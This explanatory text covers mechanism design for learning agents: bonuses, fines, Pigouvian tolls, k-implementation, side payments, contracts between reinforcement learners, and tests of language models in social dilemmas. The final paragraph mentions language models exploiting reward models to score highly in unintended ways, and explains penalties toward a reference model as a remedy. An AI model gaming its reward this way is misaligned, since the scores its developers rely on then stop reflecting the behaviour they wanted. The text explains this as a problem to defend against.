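A fine can change which route is optimal, just as a bonus can. Charging 3 for choosing long lowers its value to 4.2, while short stays at 5. A bonus of 3 for choosing short leaves long at 7.2 and raises short to 8. The learner prefers short by 0.8 under both schemes. Whichever route it takes, it has 3 less under the fine, and it cannot affect that difference. A person or firm that is free to leave may still accept the bonus and refuse the fine.

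The threshold is sharp only for a learner that always takes the best action. The hedging learner from earlier, with a temperature of 1, takes short 10% of the time without a bonus, 23% with a bonus of 1, 50% with 2.2 and 69% with 3. The bonus needed also scales with the task's other rewards. If the designer doubles those rewards, long is better by 4.4, and a bonus of 3 is no longer enough to make short optimal.

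### A principal with a budget

In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study a principal who pays an agent to behave differently in an MDP. In one of their examples, a navigation app can offer drivers coupons to explore little-used roads or pass its advertisers' shops.

The agent and the principal each have their own reward function, but only the agent acts. Before it does, the principal announces a bonus for each combination of state and action. The bonuses cannot be negative, and their total cannot exceed a budget B. The agent then picks the policy that maximises the undiscounted total of its own rewards and the bonuses over a fixed number of steps. If several policies tie, it picks the one the principal likes best.

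In one example, the agent's favourite path gives it 8 and gives the principal 2. A second path gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the principal can make the second path as rewarding to the agent as the first, and so raise its own reward from 2 to 3.5. Doing the same for the third path would require a budget of 2. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that when actions have deterministic outcomes, a budget of B can induce exactly those policies that give the agent at most B less than its best policy.

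The cheapest bonuses leave the agent no better off than before, since the second path now gives it 7 + 1 = 8. The same is true from every state onwards, so the principal can calculate each state's bonus separately. Suppose the middle state in the two-route problem also offers an action with a reward of 6, and the principal prefers it to the action with a reward of 8. A bonus of 2 makes the two actions equally good for the agent, but the middle state is still worth 8 to it, so the gap at the start is still 2.2.

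*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (2025) applies the same minimum to players arranged in a tree, where each player can pay those directly below it. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree because a player who pays others for help counts that payment as a cost when someone above asks for something.

Random transitions make the principal's problem harder. Suppose the agent moves at random to one of three places, and in each place it can do the principal a favour. The favours cost the agent 2, 3 and 4, and are worth 3, 5 and 7 to the principal. The expected cost of doing a favour wherever the agent ends up is 3. But the agent decides after it arrives, so the principal has to promise the full cost in each place, which takes a budget of 9.

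With a budget of 5, the principal can't buy all three favours. The third gives the best return per unit of budget, but it leaves too little for either of the others. Buying the first two is better, because together they are worth 8 and the third is worth only 7. With many places, this becomes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space. Ben-Porat and colleagues use it to prove that the principal's problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

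They then give approximate algorithms for two kinds of task, both of which are still NP-hard to solve exactly:

| | Stochastic trees | Deterministic tasks with H steps |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Actions can have random results, but only one state leads to each state | Actions have certain results, and different routes can lead to the same state |
| Algorithm | STAR | DFAR |
| Budget it needs | B(1 + α) | B + Hε |
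| What the principal gets | At least the best result possible with B | At most Hε less than the best result possible with B |

The principal can make α and ε as small as it likes, but smaller values make the calculation longer. Halving α multiplies the bound on STAR's running time by eight. If all the rewards are multiples of ε, DFAR finds an exact solution without the extra budget.

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random tasks with five steps and ten possible actions at each. Without a budget, the principal averaged 2.5, the same as if the agent moved at random, because the principal's and agent's reward functions were unrelated. With a budget of 1, DFAR's average fell between its guarantee and the true optimum, which the researchers found by checking every path. Tests on random tasks of this size show that the algorithm performs as proved, but not how a real app and its users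 would behave.

### Paying what the choice is worth to others

These algorithms require the principal to know the agent's rewards. If the principal instead asks the agent how much payment it would need to take the short route, an agent that needs 2.2 has an incentive to ask for more.

The principal can avoid the question by offering the agent what the choice is worth to the principal. Suppose the principal gains 3 if the agent takes short. If it offers 3, an agent whose gap is 2.2 accepts and an agent whose gap is 4 refuses. Each decision is the better one for the principal and agent together. The offer is the externality term with only one other party. The principal keeps none of the gain unless it also charges the same fee for either route, which would correspond to h_i.

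A road toll uses the same idea for a crowd. In Pigou's network, which Garrido-Merchán works through, drivers can take one of two roads. The upper road always costs a driver 1 in travel time. The lower road costs x, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The lower road is never the slower one, so everybody takes it and the total cost is 1. A planner would minimise

x × x + (1 − x) × 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, for a total of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

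An extra driver on the lower road slows down everyone already there, for a total delay of x. If the authority charges each driver that amount, the lower road costs 2x including the toll. Drivers switch roads until 2x = 1, which gives the planner's split. A fixed toll of 0.5 would do the same here, but other fixed tolls would not:

| Toll on the lower road | Share of drivers on it | Total travel cost |
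|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A toll of 1 is as bad as no toll, because it empties the lower road. The same toll on both roads would have no effect.

Drivers gain nothing from the toll itself. At a toll of 0.5, half spend 1 on the upper road, and the other half spend 0.5 in time and 0.5 in money. The authority collects the whole saving of 0.25. If it shares this equally among all drivers, each one's cost falls to 0.75. This refund is harmless, unlike the equal refund in the three-agent project, because a single driver in a large crowd has almost no effect on the total revenue.

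In their survey of social harm among learning agents, Ng and colleagues point out that such a tax requires an authority that knows the price of the harm fairly accurately and can make people pay it. The alternative is to issue a limited number of tradable permits. In Pigou's network, permits for half the drivers would sell for 0.5, because the lower road would save that much time. The authority would still have to choose the number of permits, but not their price.

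An authority that does nothing can still know how bad the result might be. Garrido-Merchán notes that if every road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, the total travel time of selfish drivers is at most 4/3 of the optimum, which is the ratio in Pigou's network. The same bound applies to the average travel time of learners that do no worse in the long run than they would have done on the best single route.

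### Sharing rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

A designer can also change behaviour by paying each player the other's payoff on top of its own. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The table shows the game, the same game with shared rewards, and a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5:

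| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Original payoffs | Each receives the sum | A defector pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the original game, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. With shared rewards, each player loses 1 by defecting, because the added amount is always 2 higher when the player cooperates.

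Giving each player only a fraction s of the other's payoff would also make cooperating the better choice if s is above 1/2, because cooperating adds 2s to the player's total and subtracts 1. But as the three-agent project showed, an organiser who doesn't know the valuations can't safely cut the externality term this way.

Sharing rewards does not always lead to the best outcome. In the earlier crate problem, the robots could stay at the worse site even though each one's reward rose and fell with the team's score.

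If the rewards are money, the designer has to find an extra 4 when both players cooperate. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same game, with 3 subtracted from every payoff, and describes a contract that needs no outside money. A player gains 1 by defecting but pays 1.5 under the contract, so cooperating is always better by 0.5. If both players cooperate, neither pays anything.

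### Promises that nobody has to pay

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, ask how cheaply an outsider can steer a game if it can only promise money. In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on a provider gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and each agent gets half that provider's amount if both choose it. The outsider wants them to split up, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 10 if both choose slow.

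| Choices of agents 1 and 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the promises |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 3, 3 | 13, 3 |
| Fast, slow | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Slow, fast | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Slow, slow | 2, 2 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better choosing fast, and agent 2 does better choosing slow, whatever the other does. They therefore choose differently, and the outsider pays nothing.

For a target outcome z in a finite game, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible cost is

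k(z) = Σ_i max_{x_i} [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z_i, z_−i)],

where U_i is player i's payoff. Each term is the most that player i could gain by abandoning the target while the others stick to it. The cost is therefore 0 exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium. Making both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma costs 1 + 1 = 2. The outsider also has to promise a little more than 1 to anyone who cooperates with a defector, but nobody collects that money if both cooperate.

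Such savings are not possible with a single agent, because there is nobody else whose behaviour the promise can depend on. In the two-route problem, keeping the agent on the long route costs nothing, but moving it to the short route costs the full 2.2.

The outsider must also be able to see what the players did, and the players must believe that it will pay. If the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest set of promises is NP-hard.

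### Players who pay each other

Players may be able to promise each other payments without any outsider. The usual argument for expecting a good result, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, is that if your choice would benefit me by more than it costs you, I can offer you an amount in between. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2002) shows that this argument can fail even when promises are binding and free to make, and everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

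In one example, two people can each provide one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each ends up with 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, but either could get 4 by letting the other contribute alone.

Suppose each promises the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then never worse than not contributing, as the third column below shows. But player 1 can do better by promising player 2 a payment of 1.1 for every unit that either of them contributes:

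| Who contributes | No promises | Each promises 2 | Player 1 promises 1.1 per unit instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only player 1 | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only player 2 | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1's payment for its own contributions cancels part of the 2 that player 2 has promised, so player 1 now does better by not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then contributes alone to get 0.1 instead of nothing. Player 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, while their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

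Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the amount it could secure if it alone made promises. Here it is 3 for each player. They prove that in a two-player game, a definite set of promises can support an outcome only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. The players in this example would need 6 in total, but they can produce at most 4. Side payments can even destroy an existing good equilibrium. In another of their games, the best outcome is an equilibrium worth 2 to each player, but it does not survive because each player's solo payoff is 3.

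Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an even simpler case, based on the game of chicken. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are 1 and 2 if only player 1 swerves, 2 and 0 if only player 2 swerves, 0 each if both swerve, and −10 each if they crash. The highest total is 3, when only player 1 swerves. Suppose player 1 promises to pay 20 if it swerves and player 2 goes straight. Swerving would then leave player 1 with −19 in that case, which is worse than crashing, so player 1 goes straight and player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 never pays the 20, just as Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider never paid its 10, but here the promise lowers the total from 3 to 2.

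Their remedy is to limit how much players can promise at once. In each round, players add small promises up to a fixed cap, and the next round takes place only if everyone agrees. In one example, two players start from an equilibrium worth 0 to each. Another outcome would give them 10 and −3, so player 1 should compensate player 2. With a single round, player 1 would promise only 1, which is enough to make the new outcome an equilibrium because player 2 would get −2 whether it stayed or switched alone. But player 2 would be worse off than at the start.

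With a cap of 1 per round, player 1 can instead promise 1 in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs to 4 and 3. If player 1 stops early, player 2 ends the process and both return to the original equilibrium, which a single promise of 1 is too small to upset. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, such a process can support any division of the highest possible total that leaves everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. They do not prove that players will reach such an equilibrium, and less efficient ones may also exist.

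### Contracts and gifts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether agents that learn by trial and error can use contracts. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for transferring rewards, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents can then act as they like, but the contract changes their rewards automatically. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium in which no agent relies on an empty threat gives the highest possible total reward.

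The set of contracts is rich enough if it allows transfers as large as the largest discounted return an agent could earn. In practice, smaller transfers may be enough. In one of the test games, each of N agents invests up to 1 and receives 1.2/N of everything the group invests. With two agents, each unit returns 0.6 to the investor, so a charge for each unit not invested must exceed 0.4 to make investing optimal. With eight agents, a unit returns only 0.15 and the charge must exceed 0.85. The contracts in the experiment allowed charges of up to 1.2.

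Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on this game, on the prisoner's dilemma and on three more complex games, with five runs for each setting. In one of the complex games, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The contracts pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of rubbish it removes. In another, an ambulance loses 100 for every step of delay and can pay the cars in front, which lose only 1 per step, to let it through.

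In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total reward in all three group sizes, while agents without them settled on a worse outcome. In the river game with four or eight agents, ordinary training with contracts worked less well, probably because the agents had to judge a contract before they had learned how to behave under it. A two-stage method that first trains the agents under random contracts and then lets them choose contracts did better. In the complex games, it did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents, except when only two agents harvested apples on a large field. Those agents hardly got in each other's way, and training them separately without contracts worked best.

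The theorem has two limits that resemble Jackson and Wilkie's results. The agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused. If more than one agent can propose contracts, the total payoff can again fall short of the best possible.

Gifts are weaker than contracts because they involve no commitment. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that letting agents give away some of their reward does not change their behaviour in the Nash equilibria of a one-shot game. An agent that has not committed to giving has no reason to give, so the others cannot count on a gift. In Christoffersen and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, agents that could give gifts did far worse than agents that could use contracts.

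Gifts can still help when a game already has a good equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. With gifts, learners end up hunting the stag from a wider range of starting behaviour. The helpful potential in Devlin and Kudenko's two-agent game also kept the equilibria the same and changed which one the agents reached.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six large language models on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. Without an added mechanism, all the models defected throughout. Contracts and mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them, were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. Repeated play was much less effective when partners changed. Cooperation under the mechanisms increased in a simulated population where the more successful models became more common.

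### Adding to a reward or replacing it

A designer who writes a learner's whole reward seems to need none of this. The designer can make a program take the short route by giving it 1 for short and 0 for long. The designer then has no lead of 2.2 to overcome and no budget to keep to, and the program cannot refuse.

Payments make more sense when the recipient already has an objective that the payer does not control. Monderer and Tennenholtz study such a case, in which an outsider cannot design a new game, forbid any strategy or take money from the players. A network manager, for example, may be unable to change the protocols that the network's users follow. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, drivers have their own reasons for choosing a road, and the app can only add to them. Ben-Porat and colleagues distinguish their work from ordinary reward shaping, which they say does not consider two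 parties with different interests.

Tewolde and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models. Developers can make a model more cooperative through its instructions or further training, but this works only if the people who provide or use the model want to do it. A contract can work even if each model pursues only its own user's interests.

The experiments with learning agents support this reply less directly. Christoffersen and colleagues chose their agents' rewards, so they could have given every agent the group's total instead. Their results are therefore most relevant to agents with different owners. The simulation enforced contracts automatically, but those agents would need someone to enforce them. In the tests with language models, the payoffs were numbers in a written description of the game. Those tests show how models reason about payments, but the models might act differently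 if payments affected something they had been trained to pursue.

Even a designer with full control may have a reason to add to a reward instead of replacing it, because a bonus can change the decision while keeping the information in the original reward. Suppose the designer wants the program to take short unless long becomes much more valuable. With a bonus of 3, short is worth 8, and the program will still choose long if the reward at the end of long rises above about 8.9. With a new reward of 1 for short and 0 for long, the program would choose short even if that original reward rose to 100.

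The designer may also not know how to write a better reward. Developers who train a language model with a reward model often find that the language model earns high scores in ways they did not intend. Garrido-Merchán compares this to a contractor exploiting a badly written contract. If such a trick raises the model's score by 2.2, a penalty of 2 still leaves a gain of 0.2. The developers may not know about every trick, which is a reason to penalize any move away from a reference model. Garrido-Merchán likens this general penalty to a clause that limits liability. The developers control the whole reward, but they add the penalty because they do not fully trust the rest of it.
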